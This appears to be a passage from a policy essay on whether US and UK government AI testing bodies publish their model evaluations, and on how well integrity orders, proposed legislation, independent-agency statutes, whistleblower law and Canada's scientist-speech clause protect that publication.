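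### Companies

A developer's trust in a testing body depends on whether the testers are competent, will protect its secrets and will treat it as they treat its competitors. Publication can reduce that trust, because a developer that lets testers examine an unreleased model cannot be sure what they will find or how newspapers will report it.

AI companies seem to have trusted CAISI while it was publishing. In June 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing and had relationships with leading companies, according to a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. Later that month, in a letter his office released, Senator Ted Budd called CAISI's experts a "trusted resource" for America's top AI developers.

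This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reports were mostly about American companies' Chinese competitors and usually put American models ahead. OpenAI might have been less enthusiastic if the centre had just published a long report on the faults of OpenAI's latest model. Budd's letter also praised CAISI for publicising how Chinese models compare with American ones, as part of a fight to maintain American leadership. Support on those grounds gives critics like Hartford more reason to call the reports industrial policy.

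UK AISI is a harder test of whether companies will trust an evaluator that publishes, because it has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and Anthropic. It still tests leading models before release, but outsiders don't know what the companies would have shared with an institute that kept such findings private.

A company with a safe model should want the testers to be free to publish bad news. In the hospital example, a clean report cuts the perceived risk from 30% to 8.7% if the body publishes everything, but only to 21% if officials rewrite half of the adverse reports. A company that does not know how its model will do has less to gain. It has a 69% chance that the perceived risk will fall to 8.7% and a 31% chance that it will rise to 77%, which averages out to the original 30%. If one bad headline would hurt the company more than several good ones would help, it will prefer a private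 test.

Companies can also have their models tested outside government. AP noted that Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, whose access they can limit and whose evaluations they can choose to do without. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role would be left for government testers if the largest companies hire their own. Secrecy makes that question harder for CAISI to answer, because a test that can't be made public does little to help a company reassure the public.

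### Allied governments

Allied governments depend less on publication, since one testing body can send another a confidential report, but they still have to decide whether to believe it. If they know American officials can alter CAISI's public findings, they will wonder whether those officials have altered the private ones too.

The best way for evaluation bodies to build trust in their results is to work together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and before anyone could download the model's files. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The two bodies warned that their estimate of its overall hacking ability was less certain than their estimates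 for other models, because it was based on a single set of 41 tasks.

The British signature on the joint report makes the result more believable to a reader who suspects Washington of disparaging Chinese products, because American officials could not have changed the text without British consent. But either government can block a joint report. If each independently withheld half of the adverse reports, readers would see only a quarter of them.

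The two bodies also share tools. The simulated network was the one UK AISI had used to test Mythos Preview in April, and CAISI ran at least one of its science tests on GLM-5.2 with software from UK AISI. When testers use the same methods, each can see whether an odd result comes from the model or a mistake in the set-up.

Allies can most easily check CAISI's findings on open-weight Chinese models, because anyone with enough computing power can download the models and repeat the tests. Findings on unreleased American models are the hardest to check, because an ally needs the developer's permission and, since the White House's request to hold models back from British testers, perhaps the US government's too. CAISI's halt therefore affected the findings that allies would find hardest to reproduce.

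## Rules that protect publication, and how well they hold

The White House could stop CAISI's assessments just by telling the centre to stop. Several kinds of rule are supposed to make such an instruction harder to give or obey. A rule helps only if it binds the person who wants to block a report and someone outside that person's control can enforce it.

| Protection | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
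|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's scientific integrity order | NIST's staff, managers and political appointees | Political suppression or unreasonable delay of findings | NIST |
| "Gold standard science" order | US agency heads and their staff | Research or communication below the order's standards | A political appointee in each agency |
| Civil Service Code | British civil servants | Pressure to act dishonestly or with bias | The department, then the Civil Service Commission |
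| Principles of Scientific Advice | British ministers and their outside advisers | Interference with an adviser's work | Government scientific advisers and ministers |
| Social research protocol | British departments | Completion of a social research report | Each department's head of social research |
| H.R. 9363, the CAISI bill | CAISI's director | Nothing, because publication is optional | Nobody |
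| A statute making the body independent | Ministers or the president | An attempt to control a report | Courts and the legislature |
| Whistleblower law | Employers | Retaliation for a protected disclosure | Tribunals and official investigators |

### NIST's scientific integrity order

CAISI is part of NIST, so it is already covered by a rule against suppression. NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program*, an internal order issued in March 2024, bars anyone from suppressing or altering scientific findings for political purposes. Reviewers must clear reports in good time, and the order forbids "censorship, unreasonable delay, and suppression". Press officers may not ask scientists to present findings less accurately.

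Political appointees may still set research priorities, so the order would not stop a director from dropping a subject. Scientists also need approval before they make official statements that could be taken as a judgement on government policy. They can give personal opinions if they make clear that they are not speaking for the agency.

NIST issued the order seven months before the red-teaming exercise, and its terms closely fit the unpublished report. If officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the next administration, as Wired's sources claimed, they did what the order forbids. If the report was only waiting for approval, the ban on unreasonable delay applied, but that ban sets no deadline.

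Enforcement is weak because staff take their concerns to NIST's own Scientific Integrity Official, so the agency investigates itself. Nobody is known to have filed a complaint about the red-teaming report, and an author who wanted to stay at NIST had little reason to accuse the people who would decide their next promotion.

The 2026 halt is a harder case. NIST's order does not bind Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who works for the White House, but it did bind the NIST officials who carried out the instruction. They could reply that the order permits release only as far as classification rules allow. That would justify withholding a report containing classified material, but not a general halt that also covered reports not yet written.

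Other agencies have had similar trouble making these policies work. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Scientific Integrity Policies* describes two reviews by the Government Accountability Office. In 2019, the auditors found that most of the agencies they examined were not monitoring whether staff followed the policy. In 2022, they found that four health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, lacked well-defined procedures for handling political interference.

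An investigation can also find violations and change little. In September 2019 President Trump wrongly claimed that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and local forecasters corrected him. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, then issued an unsigned statement criticising the forecasters. An outside panel concluded in 2020 that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and a communications official had violated the agency's integrity policy. Jacobs kept his job, and in 2025 he returned as NOAA's permanent head.

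### The "gold standard science" order

Trump's Executive Order 14303 of May 2025, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", comes close to creating a duty to publish. It directs agency heads to release the data, analyses and conclusions behind findings that they expect to substantially affect important public policies or business decisions. A report that a leading model's safeguards had failed would seem to qualify.

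But the agency head decides which findings matter enough, and may withhold them to protect national security or confidential business information. Together, these exceptions could cover nearly everything CAISI learns from an unreleased American model.

Until agencies wrote new integrity policies, the order also required them to return to those in force on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, adjusted to fit the order. At NIST that was probably the *Scientific Integrity Program* (2019), which is also fairly strict. It allows "no non-scientific interference" in the reporting of results, with exceptions such as legal bans on publication. Returning to it would therefore not have made it acceptable to suppress an embarrassing report.

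However, NIST has shortened its public description of the policy. In July 2024 its web page listed transparency and "protection from inappropriate influence" among the hallmarks of scientific integrity, but by July 2026 NIST had removed that sentence. Trump's order is a likely reason, though NIST may have had others.

Under the order, each agency head must choose a senior appointee to handle alleged violations, so a scientist who thinks a political appointee has suppressed her report must complain to another political appointee. Like most executive orders, it gives nobody a right to sue. The red-teaming report was still unpublished when Trump signed the order, and NIST did not release it afterwards. The order had been in force for a year when the White House stopped CAISI's assessments.

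### What British officials can rely on

UK AISI's researchers are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code covers them. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the code to include integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Officials must base their advice on evidence, and must not ignore inconvenient facts or knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or anyone else. An official who feels pressured to break the code can complain inside the department and then to the Civil Service Commission, which is independent of ministers.

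This gives researchers decent protection for their conclusions. If a minister's aide told a tester to write that a model's safeguards were adequate when they had failed, the tester could refuse and cite the code. The code protects publication much less. A minister can withhold an honest report without asking anyone to lie, and a researcher who then releases it breaks the code's ban on disclosing official information without authority. Applying the same code to American officials would not have led to the release of the NIST report or prevented the 2026 halt.

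Britain also has principles, drawn up after a dispute about drugs, that protect scientists who publicly disagree with ministers. David Nutt, a professor of psychopharmacology, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises the government on the dangers of drugs. In a lecture published in October 2009, he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised the government for moving cannabis into a stricter legal class against the council's advice.

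Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed Nutt within days, arguing that he could not be a government adviser and also campaign against government policy. This is a serious argument, since a minister needs to be able to reject advice without the adviser starting a public campaign. But Nutt had been describing his own field of research. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

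Scientists then drafted rules for the treatment of independent advisers, and the government published its own version in March 2010 as the *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*. The principles leave advisers free to publish their research and to communicate their advice publicly even when it conflicts with policy, subject to normal confidentiality. In return, advisers must respect the government's right to decide on other grounds and make clear in what capacity they are speaking. An adviser with a complaint takes it first to the department's chief scientific adviser, then to the government's chief scientific adviser and the minister.

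These principles would be very useful to UK AISI's researchers, but they don't apply to them. They protect outside experts who advise the government and expressly exclude civil servants who give scientific advice, on the ground that other professional codes cover them. A professor on one of the institute's advisory panels could therefore criticise its findings in a newspaper, but the person who ran the tests could not.

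Nutt also had a university post. After his dismissal he set up an independent committee on drugs and kept publishing about the harms drugs cause. A UK AISI researcher who lost her job would lose both her salary and the access to unreleased models that made her findings possible.

The closest thing Britain has to a publication deadline is in the Government Social Research publication protocol, under which departments should publish social research within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version, and separately from ministerial announcements. Social research means the study of people and society, so the protocol would not normally cover a test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network. It might cover some of UK AISI's studies of how AI influences people, if the institute treats them as government social research.

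Even where the protocol applies, a department can avoid the deadline by never agreeing that a report is final. Departments have also lost track of research they commissioned, and nobody can enforce a deadline on a report that is not on any list. In 2016 *Missing Evidence*, an inquiry by the retired judge Stephen Sedley for the charity Sense about Science, found that only four departments kept a standard central register of the research they had commissioned. The protocol would not have helped with NIST's report or CAISI's assessments, because both were technical.

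### The CAISI bill

Since officials can reinterpret or rewrite an internal policy, several members of Congress want to put CAISI into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and four colleagues introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee replaced the bill's text, added tasks such as standards for AI agents and the study of AI systems that carry out AI research, and then approved it 29 to 0. None of the amendments the committee considered dealt with publication.

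The replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), has a clause headed "Optional publication", under which the director "may" publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". The Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, appoints the director. The text sets no fixed term for the director and does not limit the reasons for dismissal.

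The clause might still help. CAISI's director currently has no statutory power over publication. With such a power, the director could tell a White House official that the decision legally belongs to the centre. American lawyers disagree about how far that argument goes. Elena Kagan, before she joined the Supreme Court, argued in 2001 that a president may usually direct a decision that Congress has assigned to an executive official. The law professor Kevin Stack argued in 2006 that the president may do so only if Congress has said so. The dispute might never reach a court, because the Secretary could replace a director who resisted the same day.

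Another clause would constrain a director who wanted to publish, because CAISI may not make public any information that a developer has provided for an evaluation unless the developer consents. That information is also exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. It is unclear whether the clause covers test results. CAISI's staff produce them, but they do so with a model the company lent them, and a company lawyer could argue that a report on the model's hidden weaknesses reveals what the company supplied. On that reading, the bill would give every developer a legal right to veto publication of the results, which it must now negotiate by contract.

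The consent rule would have much less effect on reports about Chinese models. CAISI downloads open-weight models without asking the developer, so the developer has provided nothing that would require its consent. A law passed in this form could therefore make permanent the pattern of summer 2026, when the centre published on Chinese models but not on the weaknesses of American ones.

An integrity clause also requires the director to follow NIST's internal review procedures for publications, as far as the director finds this "practicable and appropriate". Those procedures have included an Editorial Review Board that must approve all official writing, according to a NIST document from about 2011. Such a review can improve a report but does not oblige anyone to release it.

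The bill would give Congress a little more information than it gets now. Each year the Secretary would have to send two committees a report comparing American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries and describing new capabilities that matter to national security. The Secretary, not the director, would write the report, and it need not include results for any particular model. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, but the bill has no similar provision for Congress.

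H.R. 9363 would not have prevented the halt or released the red-teaming report. It would make CAISI more secure, since a president could not abolish a centre that Congress had established, but the whole section would expire five years after becoming law.

### The Great American AI Act

In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years. The Commerce Secretary would again choose the director and could dismiss them freely. CAISI would evaluate American and foreign systems but would not have to publish the results. The same rule on companies' consent would apply.

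The draft does impose one real duty to publish. CAISI would license private organisations to audit the largest developers, and it would have to issue periodic reports on the auditors' aggregate findings, with any redactions the director thought necessary to protect trade secrets, national security or public safety. Readers would learn that some developers had failed to control a risk, but not necessarily which ones.

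The draft sets stricter rules for companies than for the government. A developer would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk, with their results, by the day it released a new model. If it redacted anything, it would have to describe the kind of material removed, justify the removal, and keep the original for at least five years. Knowingly creating a false impression of the risk would be illegal, and fines could reach $1 million a day. If Obernolte and Trahan had applied the redaction rules to CAISI as well, a minister or White House official could still have withheld dangerous details, but would have had to leave a record of doing so.

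Neither measure has become law. The two members split their draft into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the bills the science committee had approved had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, he still hoped in late November that the House would act before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses.

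The safety rules for developers are now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in place, but not the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised to investigate the administration's AI policy. A committee that can subpoena documents might get CAISI's unpublished assessments sooner than a new law would.

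A bill by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. Companies could no longer withhold a model from testing, but the testing would move to one of the most secretive agencies in the government, so the public might learn even less than it does from CAISI.

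### Independent agencies

The most reliable way to stop a minister from blocking a report is to remove the minister's power over it. Parliament did this for British statistics with the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, which created the UK Statistics Authority and made it answerable to Parliament instead of a minister. Statisticians decide the content and timing of each release and announce the date in advance, so people would notice if unwelcome unemployment figures failed to appear.

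The authority's chair can also correct ministers in public. In September 2017 Sir David Norgrove wrote to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, accusing him of "a clear misuse of official statistics" in his claim about the money Britain would regain by leaving the European Union. UK AISI's director would find it much harder to send such a letter, because the institute is part of the Cabinet Office and ministers could reorganise it without asking Parliament.

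Independence from ministers does not guarantee good work. In 2025 an official review by Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, blamed serious problems with Britain's economic statistics largely on the Office for National Statistics itself. People knew about many of these problems, though, because the figures and their flaws were public.

The American model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Congress created it in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, then separated it completely in 1975 because its investigators may have to criticise the department's regulators. Its five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By statute, the president may remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

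The board also works with companies that might be at fault. An aircraft maker can join the investigation and supply engineers to help establish the facts, but it may not take part in the analysis or decide what the board publishes. The company accepts the publicity, and in return nobody can use the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Under H.R. 9363 a developer would get similar protection, because regulators could not use the information it gave CAISI, but it could also keep that information secret.

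A statute on either model would probably have prevented the 2026 halt, because White House officials would have had no authority to order it. It would probably also have led to the publication of the red-teaming report, unless the agency's own leaders had wanted to suppress it. The report criticised NIST's risk framework, and criticism of its work can embarrass even an independent agency.

American presidents can get around such protections by dismissing officials. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak employment figures on its usual schedule, along with large downward revisions for earlier months. Trump claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that day. The timetable got the figures to the public but did not protect the official responsible for them, and her successors know that she was dismissed. Three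 months earlier, Trump had also removed Alvin Brown from the transport safety board, despite the board's independence.

House Republicans have proposed a board for AI that resembles the transport board. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board that would find the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. It would have no power to regulate, and its findings would not expose anyone to civil or criminal liability. But it would sit inside the federal cybersecurity agency, much as the transport board once depended on a department. It would also investigate incidents after the damage was done, so it would not cover a weak safeguard found before a model's release.

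### Whistleblower law

If every official route fails, a researcher may decide to tell someone outside the organization. Whistleblower law gives the researcher a remedy if the employer retaliates, but it covers only certain kinds of disclosure and does not require the report to be published.

In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal workers who reveal that someone has broken a law or rule, abused their authority, badly mismanaged an agency or wasted a great deal of public money. As NIST notes in its integrity order, the act also covers those who reveal a serious and specific threat to public health or safety. A provision Congress added in 2012 protects workers who reveal the censorship of technical information if they reasonably believe it breaks a rule or will cause one of those serious harms.

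A tester whose superior suppressed the hospital finding would have a good claim, because patients could die. She could not safely give classified details to a newspaper, but she could take them to an inspector general. Her claim would be weak if her superior had instead suppressed a report that an American model had done worse than a Chinese one. That report would embarrass the government, but hiding it would endanger nobody in particular and might break no law. She could argue that the suppression violated NIST's integrity order, but she would have to persuade a tribunal that the order counts as a "rule".

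The red-teaming report was probably somewhere in between. It described working attacks on real products, but anyone who disclosed it would have had to identify the specific danger to the public. A CAISI researcher would have the same difficulty with each assessment left unpublished under the 2026 halt, because the law protects disclosures about particular wrongs but does not cover a general policy of not publishing.

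Enforcement depends on the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates complaints, and on a board that hears appeals. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the special counsel and a member of the board, so a federal scientist might reasonably doubt that either body would oppose the White House.

British law is a little broader in that the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reveal a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. Workers must meet stricter conditions to go to a newspaper than to tell an employer or regulator. The act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, which under the Official Secrets Act 1989 can include damaging leaks about security, defence or foreign relations. UK AISI's most alarming findings are likely to concern security, so its researchers would have the least protection for disclosing them.

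The Great American AI Act would bar AI companies from punishing employees or contractors for lawfully reporting violations of federal AI law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Someone who won a case could get their job back and twice their lost pay. The act would not help government testers, and it would do little for company staff while there are few federal AI laws to violate. A developer with weak safeguards, for example, usually breaks no law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) mentions other proposals to support AI whistleblowers, which were also pending in November.

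### Canada's experiment with a right to speak

All these rules depend on scientists using the rights they are given. Canada is the best place to check whether they do, because its government first restricted its scientists and later gave them a right to speak, and their union surveyed them in both periods.

In 2007, a year after Stephen Harper's Conservative government took office, Canada's environment department began requiring its scientists to pass journalists' questions to the press office, which often decided who would reply and what they would say. Other departments had similar rules. In 2010 Scott Dallimore, a government geologist, needed approval from his minister's office to discuss a flood that happened in northern Canada 13,000 years ago, and reporters' deadlines passed while he waited. In 2011 officials in the department that serves the prime minister stopped Kristi Miller, a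 fisheries scientist, from giving interviews about her research on dying salmon.

Both scientists had already published their work, Dallimore in *Nature* and Miller in *Science*. They were free to publish their findings but not to talk about them, and few members of the public read either journal.

In June 2013 the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, the scientists' union, hired the polling firm Environics to find out how common this was. The firm invited 15,398 federal scientists, engineers and researchers to take part, and 4,069 replied. The union published the results as *The Big Chill*:

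| Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Did not feel free to speak to the media about their work | 90% |
| Expected censure or retaliation if they spoke publicly about a departmental decision that could harm health, safety or the environment | 86% |
| Knew of cases where their department had suppressed information and so left a misleading impression | 48% |
| Had been prevented from answering questions from the public or media in the previous five years | 37% |
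| Had been asked to leave out or alter information for non-scientific reasons | 24% |

Only about a quarter of the scientists invited replied, and those who felt muzzled were perhaps more likely to do so. The union also had an interest in a dramatic result. But even if every scientist who ignored the survey had felt completely free, the 90% of respondents who did not would still be more than 3,600 people, or nearly a quarter of everyone invited.

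Ninety per cent felt unable to speak, but only 37% had been stopped from doing so. Most of the others had presumably seen what happened to colleagues, or had read the rules and never tried, so a government can keep staff silent without blocking many interviews.

Justin Trudeau's Liberals won the October 2015 election, and within days of taking office ministers announced that scientists could speak freely about their work. The union wanted a protection that the next government could not cancel with another announcement. In December 2016 it negotiated a clause for its members' collective agreements that gave them a right to talk about science and their own research without being official spokespeople, though they still had to follow the public service's code of ethics. Because the right was in a contract, a scientist whose manager ignored it could file a grievance, and the union could take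 the case to an outside arbitrator.

Environics repeated the survey in 2017, and just over 3,000 scientists replied. In the union's report, *Defrosting Public Science*, 53% said they did not feel free to speak to the media, down from 90%.

The clause cannot account for all of the fall of 37 percentage points in four years. The government had changed, ministers had told scientists to speak, and the clause had existed for only a few months. Different people may also have answered the second survey. More than half of the respondents still felt unable to speak, even after their ministers had invited them to and their union had won them the right to do so. Many had the same managers as before, and a scientist who has spent ten years referring every call to the press office is unlikely to start taking calls because of a new contract clause.

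A similar clause could protect British testers, who can join civil service unions. It would be harder to arrange in the United States, where Trump ended collective bargaining at many federal agencies in 2025, citing national security. A right to discuss their research would have let NIST's scientists tell a reporter that the red-teaming report existed and what it had found, which would have made the report much harder to suppress. It would not have required the government to publish the report or CAISI's assessments.

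### What stronger protection would cost

The main objection to making a testing body independent is that ministers may stop listening to it. UK AISI's staff work in the same department as the Prime Minister's advisers and can warn them about a model and discuss a response the same day. An agency that reported to Parliament would have to ask for a meeting. Ministers might also tell it less, since they would not want an outside body to know which weaknesses worried them or which models the armed forces planned to buy.

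An independent body would find it easier to get access to secrets than to win ministers' trust. Parliament or Congress could give its staff security clearances and a legal right to information, but no statute can make a minister trust them, and trust is probably what gets testers consulted when a dangerous model appears. British statisticians can manage without that trust because they rarely need to influence a decision within hours.

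This objection has less force for CAISI. It was already under political control in the summer of 2026, and its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the administration's decisions then, so it would have lost little by being independent. UK AISI has an attentive government and already publishes regularly, so it would lose much more and gain less immediately. It would benefit later, under a government that wanted it to be quiet.

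A duty to publish could lead companies that lend models voluntarily to stop. H.R. 9363's optional publication and consent rule make sense if Congress wants as much access as possible and has no way to compel it. The risk is smaller in the EU, where the AI Office can demand access by law.

A duty to publish every completed evaluation could also lead a nervous director to leave the awkward ones unfinished, describe them as preliminary, or ask staff to report by telephone. The British protocol on social research has the same gap. A duty that began when testers first ran a model, and required only a public note that the test had taken place, would be harder to avoid and would reveal much less about the company's product. The note would have to wait until the launch, since competitors might otherwise learn from it that an unannounced model existed.
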